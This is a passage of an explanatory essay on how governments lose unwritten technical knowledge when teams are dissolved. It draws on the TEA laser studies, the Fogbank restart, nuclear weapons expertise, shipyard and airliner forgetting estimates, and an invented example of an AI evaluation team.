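# Loss of tacit knowledge when government technical teams are dissolved

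## What does a technical team know that it has not written down?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. Explicit knowledge is set out in words, numbers, diagrams or code that other people can read. Technical teams use both. In a government laboratory, explicit knowledge includes manuals, datasets and software, while tacit knowledge includes a technician's knowledge of which page of the manual is wrong.

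When a government closes, merges, moves or empties a technical team, the files tend to stay behind, but the staff take with them whatever they knew and never wrote down. The loss may go unnoticed until somebody needs the work done again, as American weapons makers found when they had to remake a material called Fogbank. The same worry now applies to the small government teams that test advanced AI models. The American one still exists, though the government has cut it back, renamed it and moved part of it. "Dissolution" here means the end of a team as a working group, whether or not anyone formally abolishes it.

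The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who started *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a face they know among a million others, but usually cannot say how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical essay on the concept, notes that Polanyi's phrase could mean either that no words exist for the knowledge or only that nobody can say all of it at once. When a government is about to lose a team, a good handover can save the knowledge if the words exist and nobody has had time to find them, but otherwise only a person who has learned the work can preserve it.

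### The laser that nobody built from the literature

The best-known evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in early 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

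In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them and later at the North American laboratories the technique had come from. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. One British group, which entered the field too late for the sample, built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to work and gave up.

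The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one where a TEA laser already worked. Their staff visited and telephoned, and in four of the twelve links Collins traced, someone worked at the source laboratory for a period. A single visit was often not enough, and people who went home and failed would telephone and then visit again. The teacher also had to have built the laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built one, and both failed.

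In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained what the articles left out. A circuit diagram shows a line joining a capacitor to an electrode, but not how long the connecting lead should be. Builders who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) too high for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laser had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and built a similar frame.

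Experienced builders also know which tolerances do not matter, but they sometimes fail to pass this on. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that not knowing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

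The university laboratories were also competing, and some deliberately withheld information. None refused visitors outright, but several answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins said the case suited the argument unusually well because the field was new and the work experimental. The literature was also improving. A later article gave scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool, and an American laboratory set out to build from it. Its staff first telephoned the article's authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call.

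The test, which carries over to other fields, is to give competent strangers the documents and see whether they can reproduce the result. If they fail, then succeed after spending time with the people who wrote the documents, some of the knowledge was not written down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports the same pattern in measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how long a crystal "rings" after it is set vibrating. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported quality factors of up to 400 million, but until 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million. Researchers from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. The physicist returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week at the bench the Glasgow team passed 100 million. One member of the team later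 repeated the measurement at Stanford without any of the Russians present.

A replication can fail because of poor materials as well as missing know-how, so the test does not fully isolate know-how. Between the visits, the Glasgow team spent three weeks on a crystal the physicist had left with them, then learned that it was worse than they had been told.

### Why people leave things unwritten

Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, a book of 2010, sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from writing it down.

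Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to how hard it is to put into words. *Relational* tacit knowledge, the weak kind, is what people could describe if someone made the effort. *Somatic* tacit knowledge, the medium kind, sits in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge, the strong kind, belongs to a group and its shared way of life, and newcomers pick it up by taking part. In Collins's example of a master baker, engineers can mechanise much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes somebody who knows what other people expect of bread.

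Relational knowledge, the weak kind of tacit knowledge, matters most to a government that has some warning. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping secrets, or the expert may not realise what the other person needs to hear and the other person may not know what to ask. Collins's sapphire paper adds that journals lack the space for every detail. Looking back, Collins judged that a lot of what the laser builders knew was relational, such as the length of the lead, which one sentence would have conveyed.

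Government teams face versions of all these obstacles. Security rules or a company's commercial secrets keep some information out of shared documents. Staff start the next job before anyone has written up the last one. Whoever does write it up usually writes for a close colleague who already knows the reasons for any unusual steps.

Learners, though, find it hard to tell relational knowledge from the other kinds, because until someone spells it out, they can only get it by spending time with a person who has it. Most work also involves all three kinds. Software teams presumably rely little on somatic skill, while a workshop that handles difficult materials relies on it much more.

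People follow some working practices without realising that they matter. The sapphire paper describes how a visitor can pick up such a habit from experimenters without anyone noticing. Early laser builders copied short leads in this way. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can hardly count as knowledge, since nobody knew anything about the lead and the right length survived only because people copied it. The objection is fair as philosophy, but it makes matters worse for a team about to close, because an exit interview cannot recover what nobody is aware of. Continuing the work or keeping the apparatus itself can preserve such practices.

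Philosophers also dispute the collective kind. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* argues that a social account of how people come to understand one another explains the same facts without assuming that a group possesses anything as a group. The dispute makes little difference to a personnel office, because on either view newcomers learn the judgement by working beside people who have it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrates instead on the relational kind, which is more useful for planning a handover, although Collins had treated it as less interesting in theory.

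A team that ends early in the life of its field has more unwritten knowledge to lose than one that ends after the methods have settled. As scientists come to understand a technique, they learn to state what they had been doing without noticing, and eventually someone packages the procedure so that it takes little skill to run.

### Where an organisation keeps what it knows

Management researchers have listed the places where an organisation keeps its knowledge. James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson (1991) named individuals, culture, procedures, the structure of roles and the physical workplace, along with outside sources such as former employees. Linda Argote and Paul Ingram (2000) emphasised members, tools and tasks, and the networks that connect them. *Knowledge transfer in organizations* (Argote and Fahrenkopf, 2016) reviews the next fifteen years of research and uses much the same categories.

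For a government technical team, the lists come down to five stores:

- people, with their skills and judgement;
- tools, including software and equipment;
- routines, meaning the steps that the team follows each time, whoever is on duty;
- records, such as reports, data, logs and correspondence;
- ties to outsiders, among them suppliers, companies, other agencies and former staff.

A team also knows who knows what, and this knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any one member. Researchers call it transactive memory. Argote and Ren (2012), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, describe how it grows. When one member handles a certain kind of problem well, the others notice and send that member the next one, so the member becomes more specialised. This takes time and shared work, and it makes each person's expertise partly dependent on the others. Argote and Ren imagine a market research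 team in which one person samples and analyses data, another writes the questions and a third runs the surveys. If the question writer moves to a new team, the new colleagues may assume that question writers also do the sampling.

Argote and Ren cite field evidence that supports this. Surgeons who performed the same operation at different hospitals had markedly different results at each. When staff moved between firms, the effect was greatest where groups moved together. An organisation can specify the steps of a routine without reference to the people who perform them, and Argote and Ren conclude that organisations that rely on routines suffer less from turnover. The value of transactive memory in a new setting depends much more on how many of the group's members move.

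### How a team can end

A team can end in at least five ways, which damage different stores of knowledge. The table below applies findings on routines and transactive memory to each. Most of that research concerns private firms and hospitals, so the entries are reasoned expectations, not measurements.

| How the team ends | People, and who knows what | Routines | Tools and records | Ties to outsiders |
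|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure: the government abolishes the team and lets the staff go | Both leave government | Stop | Survive only if another body takes them and can run them | Lapse, unless another body takes them over |
| Merger into a larger body | Most people stay; the shared memory thins as new colleagues arrive | Compete with the host's own | Usually survive, often on a new system | Survive where the same officials keep handling them |
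| Relocation to another city | Those who will not move leave, and the shared memory goes in proportion | Survive if enough experienced staff move | Survive, apart from fixed equipment | Local ties weaken |
| Mass departure from a team that still exists on paper | Both go, often quickly | Last longest, if somebody remains to perform them | Stay in place, with fewer people able to use them | Leave with the officials who held them |
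| Reassignment across government | Skills stay in public service; the group breaks up | Stop | Stay, without an owner | Fade as officials take up other work |

Reassignment stops the group from practising together, though it looks the mildest of these in a staffing table because no one has lost a job. Former members can still answer phone calls, which helps, since many laser builders solved problems that way. But experts have little time for calls about their old work when their new employers have other plans for them. Mass departure is the easiest to overlook because the office keeps its name, budget line and shared drive.

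For all five kinds of knowledge, what is kept also depends on how many people leave or move together. If a whole team transfers to another agency, it can take much of its shared memory with it. If the agency takes only the two best-known specialists, it may get less than it expected from their reputations.

### One test of one AI model

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether a determined user can talk it into giving dangerous advice. They use an evaluation harness, software that gives the model its tasks, carries out its actions, and records and scores the results. Elicitation means getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts.

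Two government bodies do much of this work. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart. Both evaluate models built by private companies, in some cases before release, so they depend on the developers for access and technical help.

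In this invented example, which does not describe how either institute works, a team is testing whether a new model can break into a small practice network.

| What the evaluators know | Where it sits | Could they write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks, and what counts as success | Records: task files and a scoring guide | They already have |
| How to start the harness, connect the model and collect the logs | A tool, with a routine around it | Mostly done, with gaps |
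| That one practice machine sometimes starts late, and the harness then scores the run as a failure | One engineer's memory | Yes, in a line; nobody has |
| Which prompts, tools and number of attempts get the most out of this family of models | Two or three people, with traces in old logs | In part; some of it is a feel for what to try next |
| How to tell from a transcript whether the model could not do the task, gave up early or declined | People who have read hundreds of transcripts | Examples help; the judgement comes with practice |
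| Which earlier scores are comparable, given that the team changed two tasks last spring | Scores in the records, the reason in people's heads | Yes |
| Whom in the team to ask about networks, statistics or the terms of access | Transactive memory | Yes, but the list goes out of date as people leave |
| Which engineer at the developer can restore broken access on a Friday evening | A tie to an outsider | The name, yes; the goodwill, no |

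An archivist who arrived after the team left would find the tasks, the scoring guide, the harness and the old scores, and might reasonably conclude that the test had survived. Half an hour with the right engineer would have been enough to record what the team knew about the slow machine, but learning to read transcripts as the team did would have taken months of working alongside them.

A successor team would also lack the clear sign of success that the laser builders had. Collins told Physics Today that a working TEA laser was easy to recognise because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. An evaluation produces a number whether or not the testers have done it well. In this respect it is more like the sapphire measurements, where mistakes nearly always lowered the reading because energy could leak out of the crystal in many ways and hardly ever leak in. Poor elicitation also lowers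 scores. A team that has inherited the harness without the skill may get a low score from a capable model and be unable to tell from the output that the fault was theirs.

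## Why was a nuclear weapons material so hard to remake?

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some US nuclear warheads. Its composition and purpose are secret, but it is public knowledge that the government had trouble making it again more than a decade after production stopped. Some journalists took this as a sign that a state can lose the knowledge needed to do something it once did routinely.

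### Closing the plant and starting again

Workers at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 to 1989, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. They stopped when they finished the last W76, a warhead that submarines carry on Trident missiles, and the building then stood idle. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the plant. It kept only a pilot plant that had made small batches for tests. Nobody was yet planning to refurbish the W76.

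The United States also stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. Without tests, it could no longer replace old warheads with untried designs, so in 1996 the Department of Energy began a programme to make the existing ones last another 20 to 30 years. Work on the W76 began in 2000, and the government needed Fogbank again.

*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is the fullest public account of what followed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, saw the danger from the start and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. Fogbank was difficult to make. The agency had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left, and the plant was gone.

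The agency had a sensible plan but carried out little of it on time. It intended to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and develop a substitute material that was easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year after its March 2005 target. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, and the people in charge had little recent experience of managing construction or applying the safety rules. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. Late in the project, the agency told the contractor to meet stricter nuclear safety requirements. The manager of the W76 programme, whose schedule depended on the plant, could not settle the dispute over these requirements because the builders answered to a different office.

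Staff practiced in the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then stopped because the agency moved the money to other warheads. When work resumed in 2004, they learned that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product. The pilot plant was meant for discovering such things, but the staff did less of this work than the agency had planned.

The agency also dropped the substitute early on, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. Its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment had warned that this assumption is often wrong. The agency had better reasons as well, since it could not yet show with computer models that the substitute would behave like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material that had worked in nuclear tests.

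In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for all the weapons laboratories and factories. It still missed the September 2007 date for the first refurbished warhead, and then went back to the substitute. By its own account, it was making usable Fogbank from the spring of 2008. Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008) reported that Y-12 completed its first set of refurbished parts in August. The first whole warhead followed in September. Meanwhile, the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads and postponed installing the refurbished ones from April 2008 to April 2009.

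GAO put the cost of the Fogbank problems at a year's delay and $69 million. Fixing Fogbank production took $22 million of that, and the substitute material took $23 million. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby, which included maintaining technicians' skills so that these would not be lost too while there were no refurbished W76s to assemble. The agency's estimates for the whole W76 programme ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion, so the overrun was between 1 and 3 per cent.

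### The impurity

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is responsible for the design of the W76's nuclear components, explained the difficulty in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". As The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes it, most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, so their successors reconstructed it from historical records. They also needed a new building that met modern health and safety requirements.

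The new plant, using the reconstructed process, produced Fogbank that was purer than the old material but did not work properly in the warhead. The old Fogbank's performance had depended on an impurity. Once the scientists understood this, they changed the process to make the new material as impure as the old.

The original makers did not know that the impurity mattered, so nobody could have written down its role in 1989. They had produced good Fogbank for 14 years because their usual process happened to leave the impurity in, much as early laser builders got the right length of electrical lead by copying one another.

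The makers knew other things that they failed to record. Experienced staff had presumably known at least some of the techniques that the pilot plant rediscovered in 2004, and a few weeks of interviews before they retired might have saved much of that work. The interviews would not have revealed the impurity. To discover it, the successors needed something to compare with their own product, such as old samples, a full log of what went into each batch, or a plant still running in the old way.

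Even if the old staff had stayed, they might not have made good Fogbank in the new plant. Habit might have been enough in the old building, but under the new plant's conditions and safety rules they would have had to change some of their habits, and they would have had no reason to object to a cleaner product.

### Did the agency lose the recipe?

In August 2009 the weapons agency issued a set of questions and answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints in full. The agency said that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it", and that it had simply met the difficulties expected when starting to make a complex material in a new plant. It said four times that the new Fogbank was as good as the original, if not better.

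The agency also conceded that many of its experienced staff had retired, and that this "further complicated" starting from scratch. Given that concession, its account differs from GAO's mainly in the use of the word "recipe". The agency evidently had some written account of the process, because its staff worked from one, but it was not enough to make usable Fogbank. Most people would call this losing the knowledge of how to make it, and Los Alamos used "lost knowledge" in the title of its own article.

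A separate dispute had already begun in the press over whether lost expertise or bad management was to blame. In May 2009, the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that the Navy had still not received a refurbished warhead, and saw the delay as confirming old fears that retiring scientists were taking detailed knowledge of the bombs with them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) that GAO had described terrible management but had not shown a lack of technical expertise. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, pointed out that the 2009 delay involved a different component, the warhead's arming, fuzing and firing system, and that the Fogbank problem was over. Lewis still thought the agency had managed Fogbank badly.

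According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, supporters of a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, had used the loss of Fogbank and of skilled staff to argue that the country could not keep refurbishing old warheads. Nuclear Watch, which favours disarmament, disagreed, concluding from the Los Alamos article that restoring production had only needed some emphasis. That seems to understate the difficulty of an effort that took eight years and failed at least once despite the support of the whole weapons complex.

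The dates help to separate the causes. The agency had estimated that relearning the process would take two years of trial runs. This was about right, since the new plant opened around the spring of 2006 and the agency was making usable Fogbank by the spring of 2008. GAO noted that the plant's late start matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. On this reading, poor management explains the programme's one-year overrun, while the loss of the people and the plant explains why the schedule needed a new building and two years of relearning. The Los Angeles Times was right that expertise had gone, but the agency could also have avoided much of the delay, as the newspaper's critics said.

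This arithmetic is rough, because the Code Blue effort may have shortened the relearning and nobody can say how much faster it would have gone with a few of the original staff. It still suggests that missing records were the least important cause. The surviving records were good enough to rebuild a process from, and better ones would still have left out the impurity. Demolishing the plant probably did the most harm, because it forced the agency to change the process when hardly anyone who had run the old one remained.

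According to The War Zone, GAO was still using the case as a warning in March 2020, when Allison Bawden, one of its directors, cited it to Congress while discussing explosives for future warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration had not produced some of those explosives at scale since 1993.

### Could a country forget how to build the bomb?

Five years before the Fogbank restart, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) suggested that a much larger loss was possible. The two University of Edinburgh sociologists challenged the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argued that the physics would stay in the textbooks, but if design stopped for about two generations and no new designers learned from the old ones, the practical skill would die with the people who had it. A country that wanted nuclear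 weapons again would then have to reinvent them, even if it still had the old diagrams.

The evidence in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) comes partly from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff. By then designers worked with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but they insisted that even these left out major pieces of physics and that it took judgement to know when to trust the results. One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and could not, because it was "too dynamic". A physicist who joined a laboratory needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

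Manufacturing depended on people as well. When a part was nicked or scratched, the factory sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the damage mattered. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. One source admitted that documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication". Another warned that no two batches of material are quite the same and that "improved" parts often fail in new ways, as makers of the purer Fogbank found a decade later.

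Earlier efforts to copy a nuclear weapon had also been difficult. After World War II, the Soviet Union and Britain both tried to reproduce the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support and a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for them, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, but the project eventually needed many times that number.

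Britain had more to go on. Over twenty members of its team had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped to write a working manual from memory. They could list the parts of the bomb and explain its principle, but they had not been involved in every stage and often did not know how the Americans had made things. Britain took five years to test a bomb, and it differed from the one they had meant to copy. The original plan was for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, including those working on reactors, but by 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 besides industrial workers. An American official later made the same point about Pakistan, which reportedly had a complete Chinese design, saying that having the cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

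This evidence has weaknesses, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi discussed. The copying countries had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, so the years they took do not measure the difficulty of design alone. Many of the designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, but laboratory staff who supported a ban agreed with them about its importance, as did the computer specialists. Every country that had tested a bomb by 1995 seems to have succeeded at the first attempt. Livermore's first two tests failed even though it could read Los Alamos's documents, but it had deliberately tried a design of its own.

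The paper also accepts that a country starting again would have advantages the pioneers lacked. The country would know that a nuclear weapon can be built. It could hire people with related skills from the nuclear power industry or from firms that work with explosives, and it might settle for a crude weapon. The paper claims only that the need for tacit knowledge would make rearming after a long gap take more time and effort than most people assume, giving inspectors a better chance of noticing.

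Fogbank supports the modest version of this argument. Production ended in 1989, and new work began in the pilot plant eleven years later. The gap affected only one material, and the rest of the weapons complex was still running. Even so, the records were not enough, and the staff had to rediscover part of the process by experiment. MacKenzie had predicted something of the kind in the London Review of Books in January 1997, when he wrote that some components are remarkably sensitive to how people make them and that production processes change in ways that are hard to document. The agency did recover the material, and although the work was slow and embarrassing, its cost was small for a weapons programme.

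### Generations and specialties

A weapons laboratory can also lose judgement without closing. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed older staff who remembered a three-year pause in American testing that began in 1958. As some senior colleagues left, the younger ones grew more confident in the results of their computer programs, which they could no longer check with nuclear tests. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

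Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, has described American weapons science as the work of successive generations. The first invented the weapons, and later ones refined them through a long series of tests. People who joined after 1992 have had to learn from simulations, old data and older colleagues, and cannot gain the testing experience that formed their teachers' judgement. In 1993, at a discussion to mark the fiftieth anniversary of Los Alamos, senior and retired staff were already worried about this. One of them said the "scary part" was that plenty of people would be willing to certify weapons that nobody had tested.

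Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, questions the uninvention argument's account of how knowledge is lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote a good deal about machinists and factory staff, but their argument depends on a few dozen designers whose essential skill would be lost when they died. Sims argues that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties, and that it both changes and disappears.

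Building nuclear weapons takes many specialties, and one can lapse while the others carry on. Los Alamos was planned as a small physics laboratory but ended the war with a technical staff of about 3,000. Besides physicists, it needed metallurgists, explosives experts and gun designers, and it hired an entomologist because biologists were good at handling tiny samples. When one specialty is lost, people in the others can sometimes repair the damage. By 2000 the United States had lost nearly all its Fogbank makers, but its laboratories could still work out why the new batches were failing.

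The people who restarted Fogbank production knew less than their predecessors about running the old plant, and probably always will, but they know more about the material because they found out what the impurity does. Counting only the knowledge that left with the retired staff would miss this gain.

Sims also describes what he calls transactional knowledge, which is knowing how to work with experts in another field without sharing their expertise. It goes further than transactive memory, the knowledge of who knows what. An inspector who finds a scratch on a component has to know which designer to ask and what details the designer will need. The designer has to know what the factory can do about the answer. They learn this by working together repeatedly, and old scratch reports would teach a newcomer only part of it.

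GAO's account of another weapon, the B61 bomb, illustrates what happens without this kind of knowledge. The Air Force had appointed an officer to follow the weapons agency's work on the bomb and warn of any problems. The officer needed to understand the engineers well enough to notice when they had left something out, but did not need to be able to design a bomb. According to Air Force officials, the officer lacked this expertise. The Air Force raised no concern about missing tests until the agency had done most of its testing and was about to start full production. The agency agreed to run the extra tests, but was due to finish them only after all the refurbished bombs had returned to the stockpile.

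## How fast do organisations forget?

Nobody measured how quickly the skill of making Fogbank faded after production stopped. Economists have tried to measure this kind of loss in shipyards and aircraft factories, where managers counted every ship or plane and the hours of labour that went into it. They call it organisational forgetting, the decline over time in what an organisation can do as people leave or practice stops. Their estimates range from no forgetting to the loss of a quarter of an organisation's experience every month.

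### The forgetting equation

The method starts from the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that factories needed less labour for each aircraft as they built more of them, and engineers came to expect labour per aircraft to fall by 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. This rule counts a plane built twenty years ago as much as one built last month. In *Learning and Forgetting*, a 2000 paper on aircraft production, Benkard doubted this was true of Boeing, since few of the people who built 747s in the early 1970s were likely to still work there.

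To allow for forgetting, economists replace the running total with a stock of experience that shrinks every month unless new production tops it up:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of experience at the end of month t, and K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier. q(t) is the number of units the organisation produced during the month. λ (lambda) is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing and K is the running total of units produced.

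Suppose a shipyard with a stock of experience of 100 stops work, so that q is zero. If λ is 0.75, the stock falls to 75 after one month and about 3 after a year, and the yard loses half its experience in less than two and a half months. If λ is 0.96, the stock falls to 96 after one month and about 61 after a year, and the yard takes seventeen months to lose half.

If a yard produces ships at a steady pace, its stock of experience levels off at q/(1−λ), where each month's production just replaces what the yard forgets. At two ships a month, the stock levels off at 50 if the yard retains 96% of its experience each month (λ = 0.96), but at only 8 if it retains 75% (λ = 0.75). In this model, an organisation cannot rely on skill built up in a busy decade to last through a quiet one.

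Nobody can observe K or λ directly, so economists estimate λ from records of output and labour hours per unit. They assume that hours fall by a fixed percentage each time K doubles, and look for the value of λ that best reproduces the recorded hours. Most of the evidence comes from times when production slowed and the next units took more labour than the total built so far would predict. Periods of steady production are of very little use because, as Benkard points out, a 20 per cent learning rate without forgetting can fit the same figures as a 25 per cent learning rate with 5 per cent forgetting. A new design or a late delivery of parts can also raise labour hours after a quiet period, and much of the disagreement over the estimates is about these other causes.

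Experience in this sense also falls by more than performance does. Benkard's estimates for one airliner imply that a factory that stopped for a year and kept 61 per cent of its stock of experience would need about 36 per cent more labour to build its next plane. That is expensive, but the factory would still need far less labour than a beginner.

### Liberty ships

Liberty ships were cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. They suit research on how organisations learn and forget because many yards built much the same ship and opened at different times. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the yards' rising productivity to learning. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used the yards' production records to study how long that learning lasted. Their paper, *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded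 that it faded quickly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on this research, gives their estimate of the loss as 15 to 25 per cent a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped for a year would keep between 3 and 14 per cent of its experience.

They also found that yards that opened later were more productive from the start, so some knowledge had reached them from the older yards. Once a yard was running, however, it did not seem to gain from what other yards were learning.

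Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built a new dataset from original documents in the National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. The essay quotes *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025), in which César Hidalgo, a physicist who writes about how knowledge spreads, puts Thompson's rate at 3 to 6 per cent a month. According to the essay, an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year at this rate, but that is true only at the upper end. At 3 per cent a month, the yard would still have 69 per cent after a year.

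With the archives, Thompson could account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to a different type of ship needs extra labour until its workers get used to the new one. If an analysis doesn't distinguish between types of ship, the extra hours look like forgetting, even though the workers may still remember the old design.

### The Lockheed TriStar

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-bodied airliners between 1970 and 1984. Military contracts usually spread production evenly, but the airline market of the 1970s was chaotic, and Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year. Benkard obtained the company's own count of direct labour hours for each plane and used the 238 planes with complete figures.

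At first the labour hours per plane fell, following an ordinary learning curve. Plane number 112, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first one took. The hours then rose to a second peak at number 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. An ordinary learning curve cannot fit that rise because it only goes down.

Benkard considered several other explanations. A strike in late 1977 came when output was already low and had little effect on the schedule. Lockheed might have been keeping idle workers on the payroll, but then hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, and they peaked as output recovered. Adding forgetting to the model explained roughly three quarters of the variation that the ordinary curve had left unexplained, with an estimated λ of 0.96.

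Benkard thought turnover and layoffs were the likely cause. A manufacturer that lays people off in a slump often cannot rehire them afterwards. The union contract added to the problem by requiring the company to fill vacancies from within whenever possible, even if that meant retraining someone, and then to fill that person's old job the same way. A single opening could move as many as ten people. When the company cut jobs, senior workers could displace junior ones all the way down the ranks. Many of the workers who changed jobs had never left Lockheed, but they were all new to their roles, as officials are when a government reassigns a team.

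In 1978 Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar, the L-1011-500, and built it in the same plants as the standard model. Benkard estimated that experience with one version was only about 70 per cent as useful for building the other, so the first L-1011-500 took about 25 per cent more labour than another standard plane would have. When Benkard treated the two versions as identical, his estimate of λ fell from 0.960 to 0.952, which would lower the share of experience surviving a year from 61 to 55 per cent. Ignoring the product mix therefore exaggerated forgetting at Lockheed too, though only slightly.

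Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski believe that even Benkard's rate is too high. Clement (2011) explains in *Is forgetting a problem?* that Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor. They knew that late parts held up the assembly line, and that airlines with grounded aircraft sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes. Once the three economists included shortages, strikes and groundings, their model closely matched the MD-80's costs without assuming any organisational forgetting. When they applied it to the TriStar, they still found some forgetting, but much less than Benkard had. The TriStar result is weaker because they had no figures for Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

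They also looked at costs around strikes. Costs at both companies rose slightly, which they attributed to individual workers being out of practice, and soon returned to normal. This is good evidence that a factory can survive an interruption, but it is of little use for predicting what happens when a team is dissolved, because during a strike the supervisors and managers stay and keep the line going, and the strikers later return to the jobs they know.

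The table below shows what each estimate would mean for an organisation that stopped work entirely. Thompson's rates, except for zero, are those Hidalgo gives.

| Estimate | Monthly λ | Left after six months | Left after a year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, fastest | 0.75 | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, slowest | 0.85 | 38% | 14% | 2% |
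| Thompson, fastest | 0.94 | 69% | 48% | 23% |
| Benkard | 0.96 | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| Thompson, slowest above zero | 0.97 | 83% | 69% | 48% |
| Thompson, no forgetting | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The estimates may vary partly because shipyards and aircraft factories differ in their work and staffing. But the estimates have also tended to fall when researchers obtained better records of what a factory was building or waiting for. The 1990 figures are probably too high, and a loss of a few per cent a month is a better single estimate for a large factory. Benkard suspected that firms can influence the rate, for example by keeping staff through a slump or arranging to rehire them later.

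### Leaving and getting rusty

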